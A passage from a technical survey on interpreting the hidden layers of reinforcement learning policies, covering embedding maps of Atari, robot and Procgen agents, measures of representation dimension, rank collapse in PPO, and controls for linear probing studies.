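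The usual advice is to use t-SNE for local structure and PCA for global structure. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, tested this on twelve large datasets and confirmed it on seven. On a set of grocery purchases, t-SNE was better than PCA at both. After a correction for chance, even the best method for local structure, a refinement of t-SNE, kept only 12 to 46 percent of each point's ten nearest neighbours on the four datasets Han studied most closely. None of the twelve datasets came from a policy network, so anyone who maps a policy should measure how many neighbours the map keeps.

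### Atari agents and the first maps

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) developed the standard procedure in *Graying the black box*, using agents that played three Atari games. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The researchers recorded the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, reduced these vectors to 50 dimensions with PCA, and mapped them with t-SNE. They wrote programs to extract features such as the ball's position from the game's images, coloured the map by these features, and interpreted the groups of points by hand.

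In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so the ball can get above the wall and destroy bricks from there. Three groups on the map contained states in which the agent was digging. Once the agent entered these groups, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network had divided the game into stages with a separate skill for each, and credited the success of DQNs to this ability.

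Another group contained states in which a bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The grouping may partly reflect value, because a DQN computes its value estimates from its last hidden layer through a single linear map.

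The map for Seaquest, a submarine game, separated states by the oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a rescued diver. The agent had learned not to surface without a diver, but carrying one did not raise its value estimates, and it never collected more than two of the six needed for a large bonus. The map showed that the network distinguished these states, but the researchers had to look at the value estimates and the agent's play to find that it had not learned what divers are worth.

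*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another method, from 2016, that replaced the manual work with a clustering algorithm. The method treated each cluster as one state of a simplified game and counted how often the agent moved from one cluster to another.

A simpler explanation for all these maps could be that the network groups images by their pixels. An Atari game shows the same scene every time, so states from the same stage look alike on the screen, and grouping by pixels would also separate the start of Breakout from the end. Zahavy and colleagues' procedure has no step that could rule this out, such as mapping an untrained network.

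### A robot gripper and an untrained network

McInroe and colleagues made that comparison with the gripper policies described earlier. Some of the policies received raw camera images, and others received short codes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. They had trained the autoencoder without rewards, on 10,000 images from a gripper that moved at random. They then drew three-dimensional PCA maps of the 64-unit layer and coloured the points by reward.

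| Input to the policy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | No clear structure | Points with similar rewards lie together |
| Autoencoder codes | Points with similar rewards lie together | Points with similar rewards lie together |

The untrained policy with codes had random weights, yet its map was about as orderly as the trained policy's. The same order appeared with four ways of drawing those weights, but disappeared when the researchers fed the networks random numbers.

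The structure must therefore have come from the input. In this task, the reward at most steps depends on how far the gripper is from the object. The codes change gradually as the gripper moves, and a layer of random weights tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so any colour that depends on the gripper's position will vary smoothly across the map. Without the untrained network to compare with, an analyst could easily have attributed this pattern to reinforcement learning.

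The codes helped the agents learn. When the object always lay in the same place, agents with codes succeeded almost every time by episode 10,000, while agents with images succeeded about 20 percent of the time. When the object's position varied, the agents with images never learned the task. In the policy that McInroe and colleagues mapped, all the points had collapsed into one by episode 5,000, meaning that the layer produced the same vector whatever the camera showed. McInroe and colleagues concluded that a policy needs a well-organized representation before it can learn to act well. They based this on seeing the two together in a few runs, which would also happen if learning to act organized the layer, or if a third factor caused both.

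### Mountain Car in 42 clusters

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) clusters whole stretches of behaviour instead of single states. The task is Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Unless the car already has enough energy, it must first reverse up the left-hand hill to gain some. The policy receives the car's position and velocity and outputs an acceleration. The reward is −1 per step and 100 at the goal, so a faster run gets a higher total.

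They ran the trained policy from 100 starting states, spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities, and recorded the activations of the 64 units in the last hidden layer. PCA needed 13 components to explain 99.9 percent of the variance, so they used PaCMAP to reduce the activation vectors to 13 dimensions. The TRACLUS algorithm then cut each path through this space into segments wherever its direction changed sharply, and grouped segments that ran close together. TRACLUS found 42 clusters with the reduction and 17 without it.

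Several choices affected this result. Remman and Lekkas set the 99.9 percent threshold by trial and error. They chose PaCMAP's number of neighbours by drawing many two-dimensional maps and picking the one that separated the data most clearly while keeping the paths orderly. They used a formula to choose TRACLUS's two settings, but TRACLUS left many segments out of every cluster, so they added a procedure that assigned each of these to the nearest cluster. Because the policy is a fixed function of two numbers, its activation vectors lie on a surface with at most two dimensions, and PCA needs 13 dimensions only because that surface bends.

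Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42 clusters to the 17 because many of the 17 mixed different behaviours. One contained both states in which the car accelerated right and states in which it accelerated left. But smaller clusters tend to be more uniform however they are drawn, and some of the 42 were also mixed, which Remman and Lekkas attributed to mistakes by the policy. If a mixed cluster can count against either the clustering or the policy, no result could refute the idea that each cluster is one type of behaviour.

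They did test whether the policy had made mistakes, by overriding its actions from two starting states.

| Starting state | Change to the policy's actions | Total reward before | Total reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position −0.35, velocity 0.028 | Accelerate fully left for the first step | 17 | 22 |
| Position −0.7, velocity 0 | Accelerate fully right for the first three steps | 37 | 41 |

The corrections saved five and four steps, so the policy was suboptimal from these two states. This does not validate the clusters, because the researchers chose the corrections using their knowledge of the task and did not check whether similar changes would help equally often where the clusters looked fine. They also altered actions rather than activations, so the test does not show that the hidden layer caused the mistakes. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that the task is simple enough that someone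 who knew it well could have found the mistakes by watching the car. Clustering the positions, velocities and accelerations directly would have shown whether the hidden layer contributed anything.

### Clusters that training encouraged

Procgen games are a better test of whether clusters reflect more than pixels, because each level looks different. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, asked whether agents in these games group states by meaning, such as "about to jump to a higher ledge". They first made a t-SNE map of an ordinary policy trained with PPO on the game CoinRun. The points were spread out, without clear clusters.

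The clusters that Zhang and colleagues describe came from a modified policy. An added module compresses the policy's features to two dimensions, assigns each state to the nearest of eight reference points, and feeds that point's number back into the policy. Two extra terms in the training objective make the two-dimensional layout match the similarities between features and move the reference points towards nearby states. They say these terms together make the clusters denser, and that this effect carries over to the policy's own features. The modified agents scored about as well as ordinary ones.

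Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces such clusters on its own, but their evidence for ordinary policies is weak. An ordinary policy could have clusters that the t-SNE map hides, but the tidy clusters of the modified policy don't prove that it does. Frames in the same cluster were less alike in their pixels in the modified policy than in an untrained model. In Ninja, for instance, the average pixel distance from a cluster's mean image was 88 in the untrained model and 142 after training. This suggests that the clusters reflect more than appearance, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the added objective.

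Fifteen people also watched clips from each cluster and rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether the clips showed one consistent skill that matched the cluster's description. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.4. The raters saw no randomly grouped clips, so it is unclear how readily they would have agreed with any description. Zhang and colleagues chose eight clusters so that most would have a single interpretation.

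In their most informative test, the researchers edited a single image from the game Jumper, where the agent looks for carrots with the help of a radar in the corner of the screen. One cluster seemed to represent "touching the carrot below". When the researchers erased the carrot from a frame in this cluster, the module still assigned the frame to it. The assignment evidently depended on the radar, even though the description fit the clips well.

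### Maps from 2025 and 2026

Some recent maps presented as showing a policy's internal structure contain no activations from the policy. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) applied UMAP to the 17 position and velocity readings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They found ten clusters that followed one another in a regular cycle, with landing on the front leg, for example, followed by pulling in the rear one. At one point the cycle branched, with 276 transitions to one cluster and 244 to another.

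They concluded that the policy had "internally" acquired these phases. But they did not record either of its two hidden layers, so their finding describes only how the robot runs.

The follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, by Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), reports that the method failed on two other simulated robots. Clustering by posture alone merges similar postures even when they lead to different actions. Adding each step's action, the next state and the next action to the clustering input made the cycles more regular. For the four-legged Ant, the new clusters had more predictable transitions but a lower silhouette score (0.42, down from 0.47). The silhouette score tends to be higher for a few large clusters when the data form a continuous path, as recordings of a policy usually do.

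Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five agents on CoinRun and used UMAP maps to judge the quality of their internal representations. The maps plot the codes of separate autoencoders trained on the frames each agent had seen. They therefore show where the agents went, and an agent that explores more widely will produce a different map regardless of what its hidden layers contain.

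*Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025) describes a robot policy made of modules. The researchers clustered the policy's module activations from 25,000 simulated episodes and interpreted the clusters as skills such as lifting and reaching. They also tracked the robot's transitions between clusters within an episode.

*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two kinds of recurrent agent, one that combines the last action with its memory by addition and one that does so by multiplication. In the additive agent, histories that led to the same state lay apart if their actions differed. To test whether this was only an early stage of learning, the researchers made t-SNE maps at several points in training. By 300,000 steps, the multiplicative agent mostly grouped histories by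 state, but the additive agent still separated them by action after 500,000.

### Do states that lie together get the same treatment?

An agent can act quite differently in two states with nearby activation vectors, even without a projection, although researchers often take a cluster to mean that the agent treats its states alike. The cart's activation vector was (2, 0, 5) at step 1 and (0, 1, 6) at step 4. These vectors are 2.4 apart, and the probabilities of moving right are 0.88 and 0.27. If the lamp had been brighter at step 1, with $B=9$, the vector would have been (2, 0, 9), which is 4 away from the original, but the probability of moving right would still have been 0.88. The distance between activation vectors depends on every unit, including units that the controller ignores, and on how each unit is scaled.

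Vectors that are close enough together do get similar treatment. If $x$ and $x'$ are two vectors in the last hidden layer and $W$ is the matrix of outgoing weights, the output scores differ by $W(x-x')$, and

$$\|W(x-x')\| \le \|W\|\,\|x-x'\|.$$

How close two activations must be to produce similar outputs depends on $W$, which a map does not show. The formula also uses distances in the full layer, and a projection may change these. Comparing the policy's outputs directly is simpler, but similar outputs can have different causes, as when a robot stops once for a wall and once for a person. In a recurrent policy, two states can lead to the same action now and different ones later.

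Several controls would make the inference stronger:

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Map an untrained network of the same design on the same observations | Structure that comes from the input or the architecture |
| Cluster the observations and actions directly | Clusters that the hidden layer did nothing to create |
| Repeat the projection with other seeds, settings and subsets of the data | Groups that one run of the algorithm happened to produce |
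| Check the groups against distances in the full layer | Distortion by the projection |
| Fix the clusters and their descriptions, then test them on new episodes | Descriptions fitted to the examples at hand |
| Mix in randomly grouped clips when people rate the clusters | Raters who would agree with any description |
| Edit the observation and predict whether the cluster and the action will change | Descriptions based on the wrong feature |

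Repeating the projection often gives a different map. Zhang and colleagues found that their t-SNE maps changed drastically when they halved the number of states or used another seed. *S2A2* makes its maps of robot policies reproducible by fixing all random seeds and starting t-SNE from a PCA layout, but a different seed might still give a different map.

A fair test must also control for how similar the observations are. In Mountain Car, one could compare pairs of states that are equally far apart in position and velocity, with some pairs in the same cluster and others split between clusters. If the policy's accelerations are more alike for pairs in the same cluster, the clusters provide information about its behaviour beyond the distance between observations.

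## How many dimensions a policy uses

A two-dimensional map of a layer distorts less when the activation vectors vary along only a few dimensions, so it helps to know how many there are before drawing the map. Researchers also track this number during training as a sign of whether a policy can still learn. Three measures are in common use, and they can give very different numbers for the same table of activations.

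### Three measures of dimension

The simplest measure is the number of principal components it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance, usually 99 percent. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the table measure how far the rows extend along each principal direction, and the 99 percent count is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \ge 0.99.$$

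The effective rank needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares $p_i$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If four singular values all equal 4, each has a share of one quarter and the effective rank is 4. If they are 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168, and the effective rank is about 1.18. Both tables vary in four directions, but almost all the variation in the second is along one of them.

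The effective rank gives more weight to weak directions than the 99 percent count does, because the count squares the singular values and the effective rank does not. For example, if one singular value is 100 and fifty others are 1, the leading direction carries 99.5 percent of the variance, so the 99 percent count is 1, but the effective rank is about 7.

Papers use the term "effective rank" for different quantities. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses it for the entropy formula, while *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it for the 99 percent count. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the effective rank of the second derivatives of the training loss, not the activations.

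The third measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe where the points lie, even if they lie on a curved surface. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) estimates it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each point and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$ around the point. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of its radius, so the chance that $r_1$ is less than half of $r_2$ is $2^{-d}$. This happens for half of the points on a curve, a quarter of those on a surface and an eighth of those in a solid.

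In general, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ has the cumulative distribution $F(\mu) = 1-\mu^{-d}$, which rearranges to

$$d = -\frac{\ln(1-F(\mu))}{\ln \mu}.$$

The analyst computes $\mu$ for all $N$ points, sorts the values, and estimates $F$ at the $i$-th value as $i/N$. The dimension is the slope of a straight line through the origin, fitted to $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest tenth of the values of $\mu$ because a few outliers can ruin the fit. They obtained 2.01 on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

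The estimated dimension depends on scale, meaning how far apart neighbouring points are. Facco and colleagues took points from a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added points, because the noise came to dominate the shrinking distances between neighbours. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a range where the estimate stays constant. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, use more distant neighbours instead, which makes the estimate more robust to noise.

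If an agent moves at a steady speed, the two nearest neighbours of a recorded state may be the steps just before and just after it, at almost equal distances. The ratio of these distances is then close to 1, and the formula gives a dimension that is far too high. Sampling steps at random from many episodes reduces this problem.

Rank can be much higher than intrinsic dimension when activations follow a winding curve. Suppose a policy has 64 hidden units, each active only in its own stretch of a corridor. As the cart drives along, the policy's activation vector moves out along one unit's axis, then the next. If all the units respond equally strongly, the effective rank and the 99 percent count are both close to 64. But the intrinsic dimension is 1, because the cart's position alone determines the vector. The Mountain Car layer needed 13 components because its activations bend in this way.

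Effective rank can also be lower than intrinsic dimension. The points in the table with an effective rank of 1.18 might fill a long, thin, four-dimensional slab. With enough points, neighbours are closer together than the slab is thick, and the estimated intrinsic dimension is 4. The two rank measures are therefore relevant to linear methods such as PCA and probes, while intrinsic dimension measures how many independent variables are needed to describe the vectors.

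### Variance is not importance

None of these measures accounts for how the controller uses a direction. The lamp dominated the variance without affecting the cart's actions, and even two quantities that a network uses equally can account for very different shares of the variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that makes two separate classifications of its input, one based on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network gets both right on new inputs, and it reads each from the last hidden layer with a linear classifier. Yet the easy feature explains over 50 percent of the variance in that layer, and the hard one about 5 percent. The leading principal components separate the inputs clearly by the easy feature but show almost nothing of the hard one.

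Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A nonlinear feature can also be computed in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measures a feature's share of the variance by regressing the activations on the feature's value, so the share counts only variation that the value predicts.

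Although these networks were classifiers rather than policies, the result is a reason not to dismiss the small components of a policy's hidden layer as noise. A robot's policy might rely equally on whether the path is clear and whether the object is upside down, but a PCA map might show only one of them.

### What the action head cannot use

In many policies, a linear action head computes the outputs from the last hidden layer's activations $x$ as $y = Wx + b$. With $d$ units and $a$ outputs, $W$ has rank at most $a$, so at least $d-a$ independent directions $v$ satisfy $Wv=0$. Changing $x$ along these directions doesn't affect the current action, however much the activations vary along them. The 56 idle directions of the gripper policy are an example. A walking robot's policy with 256 units in its last hidden layer and 12 joint targets as outputs has at least 244 such directions.

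If the policy converts its output scores into probabilities, one more direction can be irrelevant, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is why only one direction matters in the cart policy's three-unit layer, although the policy outputs two action scores.

The directions that $W$ maps to zero may matter in other ways. A critic that shares the layer can use them to estimate value, and in a recurrent policy they can carry memory that affects a later action. They also influence further training, because the gradient for $W$ is proportional to the whole activation vector, including the part that $W$ currently maps to zero. Some policies compute the spread of their action noise from the layer too, which adds outputs and so reduces the number of these directions. The argument applies only to the last hidden layer. The map from an earlier layer to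 the output is nonlinear, so a direction with no effect in one state may have an effect in another.

The number of outputs limits how many directions can matter at once, but it does not show how few a task requires. A direct way to find out is to train agents restricted to a small number of directions. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) inserted a fixed bottleneck after the encoder. It projects the activation vector onto $k$ perpendicular directions, chosen at random before training, and passes only those $k$ numbers to the rest of the network. On simple control tasks, agents with $k=2$ did as well as agents without a bottleneck, while agents with $k=1$ did clearly worse or failed. On Atari games and simulated robots, the $k$ at which performance recovered varied by task but was always small compared with the encoder's 512 or 256 units. On a simulated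 humanoid task with $k=8$, widening the encoder made little difference.

Todorov and Sabatelli also prove that such a bottleneck loses nothing if the optimal value is a linear function of the encoder's features and $k$ is at least the rank of that function. The rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, so for a single value estimate it is 1, and the difficulty lies in finding features that make the optimal value linear. Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) had reported a similar result in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*. They gave the image processing to a separate encoder, and controllers of only 6 to 18 neurons then achieved scores comparable to those of networks about a hundred times larger.

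These experiments show how many directions are sufficient for an agent trained under the restriction, but not how many an ordinary policy uses. An unrestricted network may spread the same computation over many more.

### The attainable-states theorem

Activations can also be low-dimensional because the agent visits a low-dimensional set of states. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove a bound on this dimension. The states that policies at a given stage of training can reach from a fixed state within a short time concentrate near a manifold, or smooth surface, of dimension at most $2d_a+1$, where $d_a$ is the number of action dimensions, such as the number of motors. The bound does not depend on the dimension of the state space. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, has six motors, so the bound is 13,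 compared with 17 position and velocity readings.

The theorem assumes that:

- the environment is deterministic and runs in continuous time, and the state's rate of change is $g(s)+\sum_j h_j(s)a_j$, where $g$ is the drift without any action and $h_j$ the effect of action $a_j$, both smooth;
- the policy has one hidden layer whose width goes to infinity, and its output is linear in the trained weights (though not in the state);
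- training takes very small steps along a policy gradient and has access to the true gradient of value with respect to the action.

The proof expands the state after a short time $t$ in powers of $t$ and keeps the terms up to $t^2$. The terms in $t$ contain the drift and the $d_a$ directions $h_j$ in which the actions push the state. The terms in $t^2$ describe how these pushes change as the state moves. They involve products of pairs of actions, which could point in many directions, but in an infinitely wide network the products stay close to their averages, so these terms lie near one extra direction per action. The drift traces out a single curve, which adds one more dimension, for a total of $2d_a + 1$. The error from the discarded terms is of order $t^3$, so the result holds only for short times. For all the states an agent reaches from one starting point throughout training, Tiwari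 and colleagues conjecture a bound of $2d_a+3$.

The bound was tested on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using trained policies with one hidden layer. The two-nearest-neighbour method, applied to states sampled at random from evaluation runs with several seeds, gave dimension estimates below $2d_a+1$ for all four robots. A second test used a system with a single action that drives a chain of up to ten variables. A controller that varies its action freely over time can take this system to any state, but the states reached by 1,000 random network policies had an estimated dimension of at most 3, as the bound requires.

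The MuJoCo check is weaker than it looks because it pools states from whole runs, whereas the theorem concerns a short time after one starting state. A robot that has settled into a regular gait also repeats nearly the same loop of states, so a low estimate is unsurprising whether or not the theorem applies. An earlier version of the work, *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023), had a bound of $d_a+1$ under different assumptions. Its estimates for four MuJoCo robots were close to that lower figure, and estimates this low are consistent with either bound.

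The theorem is about states, but it has a consequence for activations. If the observation is a smooth function of the state and the policy is smooth and feedforward, the activation vector is also a smooth function of the state. A smooth map can bend, stretch or flatten a manifold but cannot raise its dimension, so the activation vectors for states on an $m$-dimensional manifold have an intrinsic dimension of at most $m$, even in a layer with thousands of units.

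This consequence does not limit the layer's rank, because the encoder can bend the sheet through every dimension of the layer. The states lie only near the manifold, and an encoder that is sensitive to small differences can magnify their distance from it. Anything in the observation besides the state, such as the lamp's flicker or a user's command, adds dimensions, and a recurrent policy's memory can too. An encoder with random weights is just as smooth as a trained one, so low intrinsic dimension in a hidden layer is not evidence that the policy has learned to compress its observations.

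### Swing and stance in walking robots

Summarizing a whole recording with a single number can hide differences between situations. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, found an example in policies for Spot, a four-legged robot. They used PPO to train 15 plain fully connected networks and 15 SimBa networks to walk on flat ground in simulation, then compared the two kinds. SimBa adds normalization and connections that skip layers.

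Tommaselli and colleagues mainly measured the rank of the policy's Jacobian, a matrix with one row per action and one column per component of the observation. Each entry is the rate at which the action changes as that component changes. They averaged the Jacobian over a batch of states and took its effective rank, which cannot exceed 12 because Spot's policy outputs 12 joint targets. Feature rank is the effective rank of the hidden activations. Two networks that give the same output for every observation have the same Jacobian, but their feature ranks may differ.

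The study computed the Jacobian rank for all states together, then separately for "swing" states, with at most one foot on the ground, and "stance" states, with at least three.

| | SimBa | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian rank, all states | 9.77 | 9.85 |
| Swing rank minus stance rank | 1.36 | 0.11 |

The overall rank differs little between the two architectures, but every SimBa policy had a larger difference between swing and stance than any plain policy. SimBa policies evidently respond to their observations in more independent ways when most feet are in the air.

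The result depends on the scaling of the observations. For the figures above, each component was divided by a typical standard deviation. In raw units, the averages are 0.30 and −0.08, and the gap is no longer statistically significant. Averaging the Jacobians before taking the rank also loses information, because if the policy responds to a sensor by pushing a joint one way in some states and the opposite way in others, the two effects cancel.

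On flat ground, SimBa had a higher feature rank than the plain networks on all three simulated robots, by 17 to 24 dimensions. But in the environment that the researchers used to prepare policies for the real Spot, the plain networks had the higher feature rank, at 19 to 23 compared with 11 to 13 for SimBa. SimBa still had the higher Jacobian rank there. These Spot results come from one run per network size. A statement that one architecture has "higher-rank representations" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the matrix and the task.

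Tommaselli and colleagues then ran five policies of each kind on a physical Spot and measured jitter, the share of joint movement at frequencies above 10 hertz. On average, the SimBa policies had less jitter and followed speed commands more closely, as in simulation, but neither difference was statistically significant on the real robot. Across the ten policies in simulation, those with higher Jacobian rank tended to have less jitter (correlation −0.65). But the correlation was −0.10 among the plain networks and +0.40 among the SimBa policies, so the overall correlation comes mostly from the difference between the two architectures, which differ in many ways besides rank.

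Doubling the number of passes PPO makes over each batch of data, a change known to destabilize training, raised feature rank by roughly 25 percent in SimBa without improving rewards. In the largest plain network, the difference between swing and stance rose from 0.03 to 1.24, close to the SimBa level, while the reward for a regular gait fell from 8.45 to 7.35. The swing-stance difference can therefore distinguish architectures, but a large difference is not a reliable sign of a good policy.

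### Rank collapse

Researchers worry more about falling ranks. *No Representation, No Trust* tracked the 99 percent count for the actor's last hidden layer during PPO training. The count declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight tests with simulated robots (four robots, each with two kinds of hidden unit). More passes over each batch sped up the decline. In some runs, the rank and the policy's performance collapsed together.

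In a collapsed policy, nearly all hidden units have stopped responding, so only the constant term $b$ of the action head still affects the output. The policy gives the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state, and this randomness can look like exploration. In the game Phoenix, the separate critic still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, so its hidden layer had not caused the collapse.

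PPO has a safeguard against such sudden changes. Once an update has changed an action's probability in some state by more than a set fraction, the training objective gives no further incentive to change it in that state. This safeguard fails when the layer has low rank. Suppose only one unit is still active, with activation 1 in state A and 2 in state B. An update that raises an action's score in A increases the unit's outgoing weight, which raises the score in B by twice as much. The limit on B doesn't prevent this, because the update came from A. In a high-rank layer, the activation vectors for A and B can point in different directions, so an update for one can have less effect on the other.

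To test whether protecting the hidden layer helps, the researchers penalized changes to the units' inputs between one version of the policy and the next. Rank rose, fewer units died, and performance no longer collapsed in the two Atari games where they report this most clearly. The penalty changed several things at once, so the higher rank may not be what prevented the collapse. In the same two games, sharing an encoder between actor and critic lowered the rank but still reduced the risk of poor results. On Atari, performance seems to be at risk when the rank is below ten, which is near the number of available actions. When the rank is lower than the number of actions, a linear head can't set all its action scores independently.

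Later work finds that falling rank often, but not always, accompanies failing performance. *One Model for All Tasks* reports that effective rank and performance declined together in an agent that learned several Atari games at once. Todorov and Sabatelli found that ordinary agents learned well at low effective rank, and that rank dropped sharply mainly when learning broke down. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) studies critics. Its agents for the HalfCheetah robot met the criterion for collapse without their value estimates diverging, while an agent for another robot, Hopper, diverged in a setting that did not meet the criterion. In 204 of the 234 runs, the critic's rank was highest before any training, so much of a fall from peak rank may only reflect the transition from random weights to useful ones.

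The causes of a fall in dimension also vary. *R2R2* (2026) studied a simulated humanoid that trained 20 times on each step of experience, and the standard agent's effective rank collapsed. A penalty on redundant features prevented the collapse, but not when the researchers also forced the features to have a mean of zero.

*Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that rank itself matters, because it tested both raising and lowering the rank. Training a VLA's features to copy those of a separate vision model, point by point, had collapsed the rank of the VLA's features. A penalty on low-entropy singular values raised both the rank and the robot's success rate. In a version of the policy whose rank had not collapsed, lowering the rank reduced success. However, the penalty reshapes all the singular values, so it might affect success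 in some way other than through rank.

### How sample, layer and measure change the answer

The cart's four recorded steps are enough to show how much a reported dimension depends on the analyst's choices. We subtract the mean from each column except where noted in the table.

| What the analyst measures | 99 percent count | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 2 | 1.73 |
| Hidden layer | 3 | 2.25 |
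| Hidden layer, mean left in | 2 | 1.71 |
| Hidden layer, steps 1 to 3 only | 2 | 1.65 |
| Hidden layer, unit 3 divided by 10 | 3 | 2.55 |
| Probability of moving right | 1 | 1.00 |

The observations need two components because $R$ is always $4-L$, so only position and brightness can vary independently. The hidden layer needs three because unit 1 responds only in the left half of the corridor and unit 2 only in the right half, which puts a fold in the middle of the sheet of activation vectors. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is still 2. In steps 1 to 3 the cart has not yet entered the right half, so unit 2 stays at zero and the data contain no fold. Dividing unit 3 by 10 raises the effective rank without changing the cart's behaviour.

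Published figures can also differ because of where in the network the features are measured. In *Mind the Phase*, the smallest plain network for Spot on flat ground has an average feature rank of 35 in one set of runs and 89 in another, both after 2,000 rounds of training. Tommaselli and colleagues define the features as the values before the last activation function in one passage and as the values after it in another, which may explain the gap. For SimBa, they take the features after a final normalization step that plain networks lack, so that step could account for part of the difference between the architectures.

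## Decoding quantities from activations

The dimension of a layer does not show what varies along each direction. Probes can test for a particular quantity, such as the distance to a wall, but they are easy to misread. Over the cart's four recorded steps, the linear probe $3-(x_1-x_2)$ gives the current step number exactly, although the cart has no clock and no memory. The cart happened to move half a metre to the right at every step, so its position and the elapsed time rose together. In an episode that started 2.5 metres from the left wall, the same probe would output 4 at step 1.

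### A probing study, step by step

The analyst first chooses a quantity and defines it precisely enough to compute. "The robot is failing", for instance, needs a rule for when a failure begins. Every recorded step then needs a label, which a simulator can supply directly but which must come from sensors or people on a real robot. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) computed labels from the arm's motion, sensors in the hand's joints and the outlines of objects in the camera image, and found no labeling errors in 30 demonstrations.

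The choice of which steps to use can leak the outcome being predicted. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published method that predicts whether a language-model agent will fail at a programming task. The method scored 0.63 when they stopped each run a quarter of the way through, but 0.57 when they stopped it after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. The quarter-way point depends on the run's total length, which is known only after the run ends, and total length alone scored 0.61.

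These scores are AUROCs, the usual measure for yes-or-no quantities. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

The analyst then splits the data into one part for fitting the probe and another for testing it. Consecutive steps of an episode are nearly identical, so splitting the steps at random puts near-copies of the test data into the fitting data. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one part, and so should each task if the claim is that the probe works on new tasks.

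Most studies then fit a linear or logistic model with a penalty on large weights, and choose its size without using the test data. "Checking that the procedure succeeds and fails when it should" also helps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probe scored 1.000 when given a feature that encoded the outcome, and close to 0.5 when given random noise or shuffled labels.

### Controls and the mistakes they catch

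A probe on the raw observation, or on the window of past observations if the policy has memory, shows whether the encoder did any of the work. Sometimes one part of the input is enough for this comparison. Ahmed and colleagues found an internal feature in π0.5 that responded to the parts of the image showing a basket. If the basket always stood in the same corner, the feature might only encode that corner. But guessing from the position in the image had a precision of 0.09, compared with 0.92 for the feature. (Precision is the share of a feature's responses that are correct.)

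An untrained network of the same design is as useful a comparison for probes as for maps, because probes can score well even when the network has learned nothing. Ahmed and colleagues probed π0.5 on a real robot for facts such as whether the hand held an object. In the part of the network that produces actions, the median AUROC was at least 0.997 after training and 0.51 with random weights. In the part that processes images and text, it was 0.998 after training and 0.87 with random weights, because that part receives the image and the joint readings directly.

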